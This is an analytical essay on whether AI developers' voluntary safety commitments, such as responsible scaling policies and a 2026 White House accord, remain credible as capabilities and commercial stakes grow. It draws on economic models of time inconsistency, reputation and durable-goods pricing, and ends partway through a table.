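# Credibility of voluntary frontier safety commitments under rapid capability change

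## What developers have promised and what makes a promise credible

Voluntary frontier safety commitments are public promises by AI companies about the precautions they will take as their systems become more dangerous. The companies that make them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are called frontier developers because they train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Companies began making these promises in 2023. Governments encouraged the early ones but did not require them, and each company wrote most of its own terms.

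A developer usually sets out its promises in a safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, a limit on who may use the model, or security for its weights. Weights are the numbers a thief would need to copy to run the model elsewhere.

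*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. Nine contain capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that call for stronger safeguards. Developers worry most often about models helping with biological weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and automating AI research. Only eight of the twelve frameworks describe conditions under which the company would halt development of a model, so a company can have a safety framework without having promised to stop.

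### How an if-then commitment works

Most of these documents centre on if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to have particular safeguards in place, or stop, if a model reaches a particular threshold. In September 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published a primer that works through one such commitment from start to finish.

Such a commitment begins with a dangerous ability. In Carnegie's example, the model can advise a malicious person over a long exchange and give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Similarly, a model reaches the "High" biological and chemical threshold in OpenAI's framework if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide.

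Next, the developer must find out whether its model has the ability. Ideally, testers would give the model and some basic equipment to people without expertise, tell them to build the weapon, and compare them with a control group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use approximations. They can set laboratory tasks that pose similar difficulties with a harmless substitute. They can also have a human expert play a future model over a chat line, to see where advice matters most. The cheapest option, and the usual one when Carnegie was writing, is a set of questions about biology and chemistry.

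Such questions are deliberately easier than the real task. A model that does badly on them would probably make a poor weapons adviser, but a model that does well may or may not make a good one, so the tests become less useful as models improve. Anthropic (2026) reported this difficulty with its threshold for automated AI research. In February 2026 the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Carnegie proposes a buffer to address some of this uncertainty. The developer would act when tests suggest that a model is near the threshold, without waiting for proof that the model has passed it.

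Carnegie's example then requires two safeguards. The developer may release the model only in a form that reliably prevents a determined user from extracting the dangerous advice. It may store the model only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. To test the released form, the developer brings in a red team, people whose job is to get around the protections, and considers the protections sufficient only if the red team fails.

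If the developer cannot manage all this, it must not release the model or even keep it. In practice, that probably means halting training at the first warning signs. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which had this structure, the company could deploy or store a model if its abilities were far enough below the next threshold. If the model had passed the threshold, Anthropic first had to put the stronger safeguards in place and confirm through a further assessment that the model needed nothing stricter. Google DeepMind's 2024 wording, which Carnegie quotes, was more flexible because it let the company either pause development or deployment "or implement additional protocols", such as better early-warning tests.

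A developer can also pause without an if-then commitment. On 30 November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next one from November to January. The company used the extra six weeks to shift technical staff to safety and security work and to set up computing systems that protect weights better. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the training delay as proactive and denied that a safety or security risk had caused it. He wrote of "costly delays", which gives some idea of what a developer gives up by pausing. The episode is weaker evidence of what a developer does when its own threshold requires a pause it does not want.

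### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023 the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The seven companies promised to test their most powerful new models with internal and external red teams, to protect model weights, and to share what they learned about dangers and weaknesses. Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies had not explained how test results would affect their decisions to release a model.

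Anthropic addressed that gap on 19 September 2023 with the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of its kind. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks, and four more joined later. METR counted twelve published frameworks at the end of 2025, so at least eight of the twenty companies had not yet published one.

The newest pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, which President Trump signed with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor, and a committee of the board. As described there, all four are arrangements for checking, and none sets a capability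 level at which a company must stop.

### Forecasts, goals, promises and obligations

A commitment is a statement that limits what the speaker may do later, so that other people can plan around it. It is credible if those who hear it have reason to expect that the speaker will keep it even when the speaker would gain by breaking it. A developer that promises to test its models will probably do so, since it wants to know how they perform anyway. Its record on testing is therefore a poor guide to whether it would withhold a finished model while a rival sold a similar one.

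A company can make a promise more credible with a commitment device, an arrangement that prevents or penalizes breaking it. For example, the company might deposit money with a third party and forfeit it if it breaks the promise. Anthropic's rule that its board must approve any change to its policy is a weak commitment device because it adds a step to a reversal but leaves the decision inside the company.

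Much of the disagreement about whether developers keep their commitments comes from treating different kinds of statement as the same. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, contains several kinds, sometimes within a few lines of each other.

Anthropic makes both a forecast and a promise about protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It lists the protections it thinks every frontier developer should have, and writes of itself, "We expect to continuously meet the criteria in the right column". This is a forecast, and the rest of the sentence declines to guarantee it because attackers keep adapting. If Anthropic falls short, its prediction will have been wrong, but it won't have broken a promise. Just before that sentence, Anthropic does make a promise about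 the same protections, writing that "we will maintain equally or more robust measures over time".

A stated goal is an aim that the speaker undertakes to pursue but may fail to reach. "We will work toward a practice of seeking comprehensive, public external review" is a goal, despite the words "we will". Only a failure to try would breach it, and outsiders can seldom observe how hard a company tries. Anthropic also maintains a public list of safety targets, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and describes the entries as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". One old entry, preserved in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, also uses the words "We will". The company aimed to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for defeating its own filters that was at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to find such flaws. It forecast with "moderate confidence"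 that it would reach the goal, and reported on 19 October 2026 that it had done so on 6 October. A developer can evidently meet a goal early without being bound to, so goals shouldn't be dismissed, even though this doesn't make them promises.

Anyone can check whether a developer has kept the promise "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months", but that promise covers only reporting. In the second version of its Preparedness Framework, quoted by METR, OpenAI makes a much larger promise not to deploy models that reach a High threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". That promise could stop a product launch, but it is harder to check because OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

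The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, described the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". That is close to right about the thresholds, since Anthropic has dropped its earlier promise to pause regardless of what rivals did and now says it cannot commit unilaterally to its industry-wide recommendations. But the description goes too far when applied to the procedures. The current version sets dates for Risk Reports and promises to share each final report, unredacted, with at least 200 employees, so many people would know if Anthropic broke that promise.

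An obligation is binding only if someone else can enforce it, so a company cannot create one merely by writing a sentence that it is free to rewrite. California's Senate Bill 53 is the clearest example of a binding obligation. Under it, a large frontier developer "shall write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The developer still chooses much of the content, but it must comply with what it writes. Anthropic addresses legal requirements that differ from its Responsible Scaling Policy in separate documents, so a reader cannot assume that California could enforce any given line of the policy. The 2026 accord is only a promise because it created no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

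### Who relies on the promises

Governments have the largest decision to make. A legislature that believes developers will restrain themselves can delay a law or write a less strict one. After the September 2026 accord, Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported that the United States would stay with self-regulation. The accord may not have caused this, since Trump had already resisted calls for new AI safety rules. Promises can also contribute to legislation. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, from June 2026, listed the White House commitments among the building blocks for a national framework. In 2023, Ee and O'Brien had left open whether the pledges would help or block regulation.

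Rival developers use each other's promises to judge how many customers they would lose by being cautious. A company that trusts its competitor to hold back a dangerous model can hold back its own with less fear of losing customers to a less careful developer.

Amodei and Zvi disagree about Anthropic's conduct but agree that its promises changed what people did. Defending the company's strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that many recruits joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, and that other companies became more interested in the practice once candidates told them so. Amodei gave no figures. Zvi, a critic of the company, argued that people had relied on its earlier promises, and that breaking them made later trust harder, both between companies and between companies and governments.

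The evidence on customers is thinner. Amodei claims only that they are "sometimes" affected in a similar way. A business that believes a developer's promises can build on that developer's models with less checking of its own. Members of the public who believe the promises have less reason to press for a law or oppose a nearby data center. The White House meeting that produced the accord was meant to address Americans' fears about AI. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, the measures were intended to give companies, customers and the public greater confidence.

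All these people act on a promise long before anyone can see whether the developer will keep it. By the time anyone can, the engineer has spent years at the company and the legislature has let its sessions pass without legislating.

### Made at one capability level, due at another

Carnegie judged in its 2024 primer that even the most powerful models were not yet capable enough to pose the catastrophic risks it discussed. A developer that promised then to pause at a dangerous threshold did not have to give up anything immediately. It would have to act on the promise only when it had a very valuable model, competitors with something similar, and perhaps shareholders. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, eleven days before it announced its delay.

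The developer also has to write the promise before it knows what keeping it will involve. Anthropic concedes in its current policy that it cannot yet say in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards will then be enough. It issued nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026.

Faster progress makes both problems worse, as one of Anthropic's thresholds illustrates. The company will treat its threshold for automated research as met if, among other conditions, it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. To explain "double", it supposes that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient, which advances models as much as scaling them up 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate,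 a year's progress is equivalent to scaling them up 9 × 9 = 81 times. Suppose a safeguard takes two years to build, and the developer starts work two years before it expects to need it. If the pace doubles at the outset, the model arrives after one year, when the safeguard is half finished. The developer must then stop for a year or break its promise, and stopping for a year now means forgoing twice as much progress as it would have when the developer made the promise.

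Anyone who relies on a safety framework is therefore trusting the developer to honor it later, when the developer has a more capable model and more to lose. Whether that trust is justified depends on what will still hold the developer to its word then.

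## Why a sincere promise can stop being worth keeping

A developer can sincerely promise to pause and still prefer to break the promise when the time comes. Economists call this time inconsistency. The plan that is best to announce today is no longer the best one to carry out later, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) shows how this arises, and its simplest example is a flood plain.

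A government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, because protecting houses there takes expensive dams and levees. So it announces that it will never build them. If people believed this, they would live elsewhere, and the government would never have to act on its threat. But once houses stand there, protecting them is better than letting them flood, and everybody can work that out beforehand. People build the houses, and the government pays for levees it never wanted, even though each decision it made was sensible at the time. Patents pose the same problem. Once an invention exists, society does best to let everyone copy it, but if the government always allowed this, there would soon be few new inventions.

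Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if, in each period, it is the best choice given what has already happened and given that the policymaker will choose the same way later. To see why this can do harm, take two periods. The policymaker chooses π₁ and then π₂, the public responds with decisions x₁ and x₂, and S measures how well society does. People look ahead, so x₁ depends partly on what they expect π₂ to be. By the time the policymaker chooses π₂, though, x₁ is history. The policymaker therefore leaves this term out of the calculation:

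(∂x₁/∂π₂) × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂x₂/∂x₁)

The best plan includes a term that the consistent plan leaves out: the effect of the later policy on people's earlier decisions, multiplied by what those decisions are worth to society. The two plans agree only if this term is zero, which happens if nobody's early decisions depend on the later policy or if those decisions make no difference to society. With safety frameworks the term is probably large, because engineers choose an employer and legislators put off a law years before anyone knows whether the developer will pause.

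This problem can arise even when the policymaker isn't greedy. Kydland and Prescott's result is surprising because it holds even in a society of identical households with identical tastes, whereas nobody is surprised when citizens complain about a despot or people with conflicting goals disagree, as Stokey (2003) pointed out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*. A developer whose founders want exactly what the public wants can have the same problem.

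### A pause promise in numbers

Suppose a developer promises to pause if a model reaches a dangerous threshold. The figures here are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. If people believe the promise, the developer gains 10 today in recruits, customers and laws that legislators decide not to write. It will later lose 6 if it keeps the promise and pauses, or 2 if it breaks the promise and suffers embarrassment and a few resignations.

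A developer that makes a promise people believe and then pauses ends up with 10 − 6 = 4, while one that makes no promise gets 0. Before the threshold arrives, the developer therefore prefers to be a company that promises and keeps its word. When the threshold arrives, it already has the 10, because the recruits have joined and the legislative session has ended. It now loses 6 if it pauses and 2 if it breaks its promise, so it breaks its promise.

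An audience that can do this arithmetic won't grant the 10. (Customers reason similarly when they delay buying because they expect the seller to cut prices.) The developer is left with 0, or with −2 if it makes the promise anyway and later breaks it. It loses a gain of 4 that it would gladly have earned honestly, and the public doesn't get the pause.

A larger penalty for breaking the promise would help both the developer and its audience. If the penalty were 7, the developer would pause, the audience could predict this, and the developer would receive its payoff of 4 without incurring the penalty. Any penalty above 6 has this effect. Raising it from 2 to 5 would not help, because the developer would still break the promise and everyone would still know it. A developer that wants to be believed should therefore want a harsher penalty for itself, and several mechanisms can provide one.

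Real audiences are less certain about the figures, which makes credibility a matter of degree. Suppose people think the developer is equally likely to lose 1 or 11 by pausing, and that it would lose 2 by breaking its promise. They can then expect it to keep its word half the time, and might reasonably give the promise about half the credit they would give one sure to be kept. Unfortunately, the developer keeps the promise only when it would lose little by pausing.

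The breach cost of 2 also assumes people notice the breach. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, on why the company gave up its binding commitments. He said the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A developer that judges its model to be just short of the threshold avoids the 6 and most of the 2 as well. Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made any unreasonable calls under this pressure, but one would expect such pressure when an open breach is worse for a developer than a generous reading of a test.

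The example leaves out the developer's conscience, which can change the answer. If the developer values the harm that a pause would prevent at 5, its net loss from pausing is 6 − 5 = 1, which is less than 2, so it keeps its promise without outside help. The problem therefore arises only where the developer's concern for safety, when the time comes to pause, is too small to make up the difference. It could be too small even at a company that cares a great deal, if its leaders have come to think that a rival would cause the same harm anyway.

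### Lying, weakness of will and new information

If people believe the promise, a developer gets 10 − 2 = 8 by breaking it and 4 by keeping it. A liar plans from the start to break it, while a sincere developer plans to keep it. But both make the same promise, and later both face the same choice between losing 6 by keeping it and losing 2 by breaking it. Proof that a company's founders meant what they wrote in 2023 is therefore weaker evidence than it seems about what they will do when a pause is due.

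Weakness of will is also a different problem. A dieter who eats the cake knows at the time that it is a mistake, but the developer that breaks its promise isn't making a mistake by its own standards, since 2 is less than 6. Kydland and Prescott state that the problem is "not due to myopia", and their policymaker considers the whole future at every step. But the policymaker has no reason to count the effect of today's choice on decisions that people made earlier because they expected that choice, and more willpower would not supply one.

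No one in the example has learned anything new, either. If the developer had discovered that the danger was much smaller than it thought, changing the plan might have been right, and a well-written promise could have allowed for it. Kydland and Prescott set uncertainty aside because the inconsistency remains even when a plan specifies in advance what to do in each eventuality.

Actual retreats are harder to classify, because a developer can nearly always point to something that has changed. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". If anybody could have expected in 2023 that rivals would move so fast, the retreat looks a lot like the choice between 6 and 2; otherwise, Anthropic learned something new.

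### When reputation is enough

The discussion so far has assumed that the developer makes one promise and faces one test. In practice it makes many promises, and breaking one may lead people to doubt the others. In *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, Barro and Gordon (1983) worked out when this loss of credibility is enough to make a central bank keep its promises.

In Barro and Gordon's model, a central bank promises low inflation but gains from unexpected inflation, which can raise employment and shrink the real value of government debt. People trust the bank if it did what they expected last period. If it cheats, they expect high inflation for one period and then trust it again. The bank compares what it would gain by cheating now, called the temptation, with the present value of the trust it would lose, called the enforcement. It keeps its promise only if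 the enforcement is at least as large as the temptation.

As with the 8, 4 and 0 in the pause example, the bank does best by cheating people who trust it, second best by keeping its promise to them, and worst if they don't trust it. Because the bank would cheat them if it could, people may not trust it, which leaves it with the worst outcome.

Zero inflation would be the ideal promise, but it isn't credible in this model, because the loss that follows cheating is only as large as the gain and comes a period later, so it counts for less. If q is the value today of one unit next period, the lowest inflation rate the bank can credibly promise is (1 − q)/(1 + q) times the rate people would expect from a bank that promised nothing. That is about 5 percent of the expected rate when q = 0.9, and a third of it when q = 0.5. The analogy with AI is loose, but it suggests that a developer that can't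 credibly promise to stop for as long as it takes might still credibly promise to stop for a month.

A similar comparison gives a simple condition for a developer that has to keep a promise period after period. Let b be what trust is worth to it each period, let T be its one-off gain from a breach, and let δ be its discount factor, the value today of one unit next period. Suppose that people never forgive. A breach today costs the developer b next period, which is worth δb now, and b in the period after that, which is worth δ²b now, and so on forever. The total is

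δb + δ²b + δ³b + … = δb/(1 − δ),

so the developer keeps its promise as long as T ≤ δb/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.9 and b = 1, the limit is 0.9/0.1 = 9. In the pause example, the developer gained 6 − 2 = 4 by breaking its word. A reputation worth 1 per period would have been enough to hold it.

The limit is lower if people forgive. If trust returns after five periods, the developer stands to lose only 9 × (1 − 0.9⁵), or about 3.7, which would no longer stop a breach worth 4. If trust returns after one period, the loss is only 0.9. Barro and Gordon note that a policymaker who could restore a lost reputation at once would face no enforcement. One reason they give for not punishing forever is that people who sometimes mistake bad luck for cheating will end up punishing the innocent. Outsiders who watch a developer miss a safeguard often can't tell whether it broke its word or tried and failed, so they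 have some reason to be lenient.

### When the gain from a breach grows

The analysis above held T fixed, but here it starts at 3 and grows by half each period, as it might if each new model were worth much more than the last. The table shows two cases, both with δ = 0.9. Trust is worth 1 every period in one case, and its value also grows by half each period in the other. To be cautious, the limit in the growing case is calculated as if trust stayed at its current value in all future periods.

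| Period | Gain from a breach (T) | Limit if trust stays at 1 | Limit if trust grows too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 9 | 13.5 |
| 3 | 6.75 | 9 | 20.25 |
| 4 | 10.125 | 9 | 30.375 |

If trust stays at 1, the promise seems safe for three periods and fails in the fourth. With full information, it fails in period 1. Everyone can see that the developer will break its word in period 4 and that the temptation only grows after that, so nobody will trust it from period 4 onward. The developer therefore has no future trust to lose in period 3, so it breaks its word and takes the 6.75. People foresee that too, which removes the reason to keep the promise in period 2, and then in period 1.

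If the value of trust grows as fast as the gain from a breach, that gain never exceeds a third of the limit, so there is no future breach to foresee and the commitment doesn't unravel. Rapid progress doesn't undermine reputation by itself, but it does if the gain from a breach grows faster than the value of trust for long enough to exceed the limit.

There is decent evidence that the gain from breaking a promise is growing. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). A pause on new models would leave existing sales in place for a while, but perhaps not for long. Anthropic told investors that new models drive its sales and that a developer can stay at the frontier only by releasing them continuously (Wang and Soni, *Anthropic warns AI may pose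 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, 2026). It also acknowledged that new models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. That would make a required pause longer and so more expensive.

The value of trust is probably growing as well, since a company with more customers has more of them to lose. If both quantities rise in line with revenue, the developer is in the last column of the table and its reputation holds. A belief that the contest will end seems more threatening. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's October 2026 registration document, Zvi concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. A developer that expects somebody to win for good soon has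 less reason to care about its reputation afterwards.

Barro and Gordon's reasoning also applies when the relationship can end. If everyone knows when it will end, trust unravels from the last period backwards. If it could end in any period but no one knows which, the chance of its ending lowers the effective discount factor. With δ = 0.9 and a one-in-four chance each period that the race ends and reputation stops mattering, the effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. The limit then falls from 9 to about 2.1, so even the opening temptation of 3 exceeds it.

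### What a small doubt can do

Complete unravelling is a strange prediction, because companies with finite futures do behave as if they had reputations to protect. The economist Reinhard Selten illustrated the puzzle with a chain store that faces a fixed number of would-be competitors, one town at a time. The store loses 1 if it fights a newcomer, gets 0 if it gives way, and earns more than 1 if the newcomer stays out. In the last town, it has no later competitors to scare off, so it gives way. Fighting in the second-last town is then pointless too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so the store never fights. Yet intuitively, it should fight early to scare off the rest.

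Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a little doubt about the store's preferences restores the common-sense result. Suppose the newcomers think there is a 10 percent chance that the store prefers fighting to giving way. Each newcomer gains ½ if the store gives way and loses ½ if it fights. An ordinary store, which would rather give way, now has a reason to fight, because giving way even once would reveal that it is ordinary. Knowing this, newcomers stay out of the first seventeen towns in a chain of twenty, even though they think the store is probably ordinary. When a newcomer first enters, with three towns left, an ordinary store fights with probability one-third.

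The logic applies to AI, although the numbers don't carry over, because the store faces the same temptation in each town and a developer may face a growing one. If the public sees even a modest chance that a developer would pause no matter how much it lost by doing so, an ordinary developer has reason to behave like a principled one while enough future periods remain. Reputation can therefore work in the early periods, even when everyone suspects that it will eventually fail.

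While temptation is low, an ordinary developer and a principled one behave the same way, so people can't tell from a developer's record which kind it is. The two behave differently only when breaking a promise becomes valuable enough, which is when the public most needs to know. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, similarly argues that developers' statements of ethical commitment can't signal ethical intent on their own, because they would first have to reliably accompany ethical behavior. Rosenstock adds that a company can send some signals without changing much, while more demanding signals may be incompatible with competitive success.

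In Barro and Gordon's model, when the gains from surprise inflation vary over time, the best credible policy is to accept some pain in quiet periods to build trust, then use that trust to create surprise inflation in emergencies such as wars. This is defensible for a central bank, and the public can expect it. But it should worry anyone relying on a developer's promise to pause, because the developer's emergency is a very capable and possibly dangerous model, which is the situation the promise was made for.

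### Whether investors will force the issue

The cost of a pause has so far been just a number. In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht gave an argument about where it comes from and why it would win. Their essay is also available in audio as The Nonlinear Library's *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* (2024). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Even a developer that cares mainly about safety has to stay at the frontier, since that is where it can learn how the most capable models behave and attract the people it needs.
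2. Staying there takes so much computing power that only large technology companies and, to a lesser extent, large investors can pay for it.
3. These funders want a return. If they suspect that a developer might shelve a model they spent billions on, for reasons beyond legal liability, they will fund a less cautious developer.
4. A developer must therefore act as a profit maximizer or lose its place to one that does.
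5. Nobody outside the company can enforce its safety framework, and public pressure is too weak to make up for that. Meta had no such framework at the time, and Hermle and Leicht saw no sign that this had hurt its AI business.

They concluded that developers would discard their frameworks once they became inconvenient. Their main evidence about funders was the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, when Microsoft came close to taking most of the company's computing power and staff within hours.

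Gallagher, writing for the watchdog group the Midas Project, thinks events have confirmed the prediction, because in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The prediction was right about that promise, but it is less clear that it was right about the reason. Kaplan blamed competitors and didn't mention investors. Hermle and Leicht could answer that competitors matter because funders can switch to them, and that may be part of the reason. But a developer with no investors would feel the same pressure if it was determined to stay at the frontier.

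The claim about funders' power is easier to test now that Anthropic has published its finances and share structure. The Financial Times' April 2026 column *AI companies are just companies* looks wrong about Anthropic when it says that chief executives "will be sacked" if they balance safety and competition in a way that displeases their investors. Zvi explains that Anthropic's founders collectively control a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, however many new shares the company issues. Investors would also struggle to put pressure on the company by withholding money, because by the end of June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and still had about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments.

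But financial obligations can constrain a developer even when investors can't outvote its founders. Zvi cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. That averages $45 billion to $64 billion a year, while the company's revenue for the twelve months to September 2026 was $35 billion. Anthropic has in effect promised its suppliers that it will keep growing. It could probably afford a short pause, but an indefinite one would make it hard to pay these bills. The founders agreed to them, and their 50.1 percent of the votes wouldn't release the company from paying. So Hermle and Leicht seem to have overrated investors' control over developers, at least in this case, but they are broadly right that the scale of spending makes a long pause very expensive.

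Defenders of the developers might reply that Anthropic and OpenAI differ from ordinary companies because both are public benefit corporations, which pledge to balance shareholders' interests with the public good. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis explains the difference using the sale of Twitter. Twitter's directors had a duty to shareholders, so they could not have rejected Elon Musk's very high offer on the grounds that they distrusted him. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered other things.

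That protects a board that wants to pause, but it does much less to make a reluctant board pause, since experts quoted in the same article say Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the company's directors, but according to Zvi the founders and employees together can overrule it. Founder control keeps investors from either forcing or preventing a breach.

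A developer's mission can even be its reason for breaking a promise. Hermle and Leicht observe that a safety-minded developer can always argue that it needs profits to buy the talent and computing power its safety work requires. This argument may be sincere, just as Kydland and Prescott's policymaker was trying to do the best thing for society at every step.

Another reply is that staff wouldn't tolerate a breach. If many recruits joined Anthropic for its responsible practices, as Amodei says, they could also leave if it abandoned those practices. Their departure would add to the cost of a breach, and if enough key staff were ready to go, it could raise that cost from 2 to above 6. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, a post from November 2025, gives reasons to doubt that they would leave. A company can follow its financial interests even if virtually every employee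 would prefer otherwise, for instance by hiring people whose beliefs happen to suit it. Employees also face a collective action problem, since each one who resigns gives up a salary and shares but changes very little alone. The OpenAI episode also shows that staff who can easily leave can strengthen either side, since the prospect of losing them worked against the board.

The most promising reply is that trust is worth money. Hermle and Leicht concede part of this, namely that a safe and reliable model is often also the best product. In the filing that Wang and Soni reviewed, Anthropic told investors it believes "the market will reward" reliable, trustworthy and secure AI. Anthropic is therefore betting that b in the reputation condition is large and will stay large.

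Customers can be expected to pay for precautions that protect them, but a pause mostly protects other people. A hospital that buys access to a model will leave if the model leaks patient records. But it gains little when the developer withholds its next model because a stranger might use it to make a weapon, and it may even lose by going without the better model. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, raised a similar doubt with Boston 25 News, asking whether Anthropic and OpenAI would rethink some of their guardrails as they face more competition from open Chinese models that will probably answer anything. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic told investors the returns on its safety spending are unclear, and that safety has to compete with computing power and expensive staff for limited funds.

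## The durable-goods problem and what it says about safety standards

The developer in the pause example made one promise and later faced one choice. A real developer can rewrite its safety framework many times, and everyone who relies on the current version knows it may change again. Sellers of durable goods have a similar problem. Once the most eager customers have bought at a high price, the seller gains by cutting the price for everyone else. Customers who expect the price cut wait to buy, so the seller earns less from the high price than it hoped.

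Coase argued in *Durability and Monopoly* (1972) that a seller of a durable good could be unable to charge much more than cost, even with no rivals. Economists call this claim the Coase conjecture. His example, as McAfee and Wiseman recount in *Capacity Choice Counters the Coase Conjecture* (2008), was someone who owned all the land in the United States. After selling some of it at the most profitable price, the owner could make more money by selling more at a slightly lower price, and then lowering the price again. If the owner can change the price quickly, buyers lose almost nothing by waiting, so hardly anyone pays a high price even on the first day.

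### A worked example

Suppose that buyers' values for a good are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that each buyer wants one unit, and that the good costs nothing to produce. At a price of p, everyone with a value above p buys, so the seller earns p(1 − p). This is highest at p = 0.5, where half of the buyers purchase the good and the seller earns 0.25. A seller that could commit to a price would choose 0.5 and never change it.

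Without commitment, the seller won't keep the price at 0.5. The remaining buyers have values below 0.5, and the seller could earn another 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 by cutting the price to 0.25. A buyer with a value of 0.6 gains 0.1 by paying 0.5 now. Waiting for the cut would bring a gain of 0.35 one period later, which is worth about 0.26 today if the discount factor δ is 0.75. So this buyer waits, and the seller loses a sale it expected to make at 0.5.

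To find prices consistent with this reasoning, suppose there is no final period and buyers with values up to v remain. Their market is a smaller copy of the original, so we can look for a solution in which the seller always sets a price proportional to v. Each period, everyone with a value above λv buys, where λ is a fixed fraction.

1. The buyer with value w = λv must be indifferent between buying and waiting. Let a be the share of their own value that this buyer pays. The price is aw now and aλw next period, so w − aw = δ(w − aλw), which gives a = (1 − δ)/(1 − δλ).
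2. Prices and the number of buyers both scale with v, so the seller's total profit is βv² for some number β. One extra buyer at the top of the market would buy immediately and add the current price, aλv, to that total. Profit therefore grows at the rate 2βv = aλv, and β = aλ/2.
3. The seller chooses w to maximize aw(v − w) + δβw², which is today's revenue plus the present value of later sales. The best choice satisfies a(v − 2w) + 2δβw = 0. Substituting for w and β reduces this to δλ² − 2λ + 1 = 0.
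4. Write s = √(1 − δ). The solution below 1 is λ = 1/(1 + s), and the first step then gives a = s. In the full market, where v = 1, the opening price is s/(1 + s), and the seller's profit is half of that.

At δ = 0.75, s is 0.5. The seller opens at 1/3, buyers with values above 2/3 accept, and the price then falls to 2/9, 4/27 and so on. A buyer with a value of exactly 2/3 gains 1/3 by buying now. Waiting one period would gain 2/3 − 2/9 = 4/9, which is also worth 1/3 today. The seller earns 1/6, or about 0.167, compared with 0.25 if it could commit. Rawat's *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2026) reached the same profit by working backwards from a final period 200 periods away. At δ = 0.99, the opening price falls to about 0.091 and the profit to about 0.045, less than a fifth of what the seller would earn with commitment.

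### The cost of being able to revise

A period is the time between one chance to change the price and the next. When those chances come more often, periods are shorter and δ is closer to 1. The table applies the formula above to buyers and sellers who value a gain next year at 75 percent of the same gain today.

| Seller can change the price | δ between changes | Opening price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
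| Never | – | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Every year | 0.750 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| Every quarter | 0.931 | 0.209 | 0.104 |
| Every month | 0.976 | 0.133 | 0.067 |
| Every week | 0.994 | 0.069 | 0.035 |

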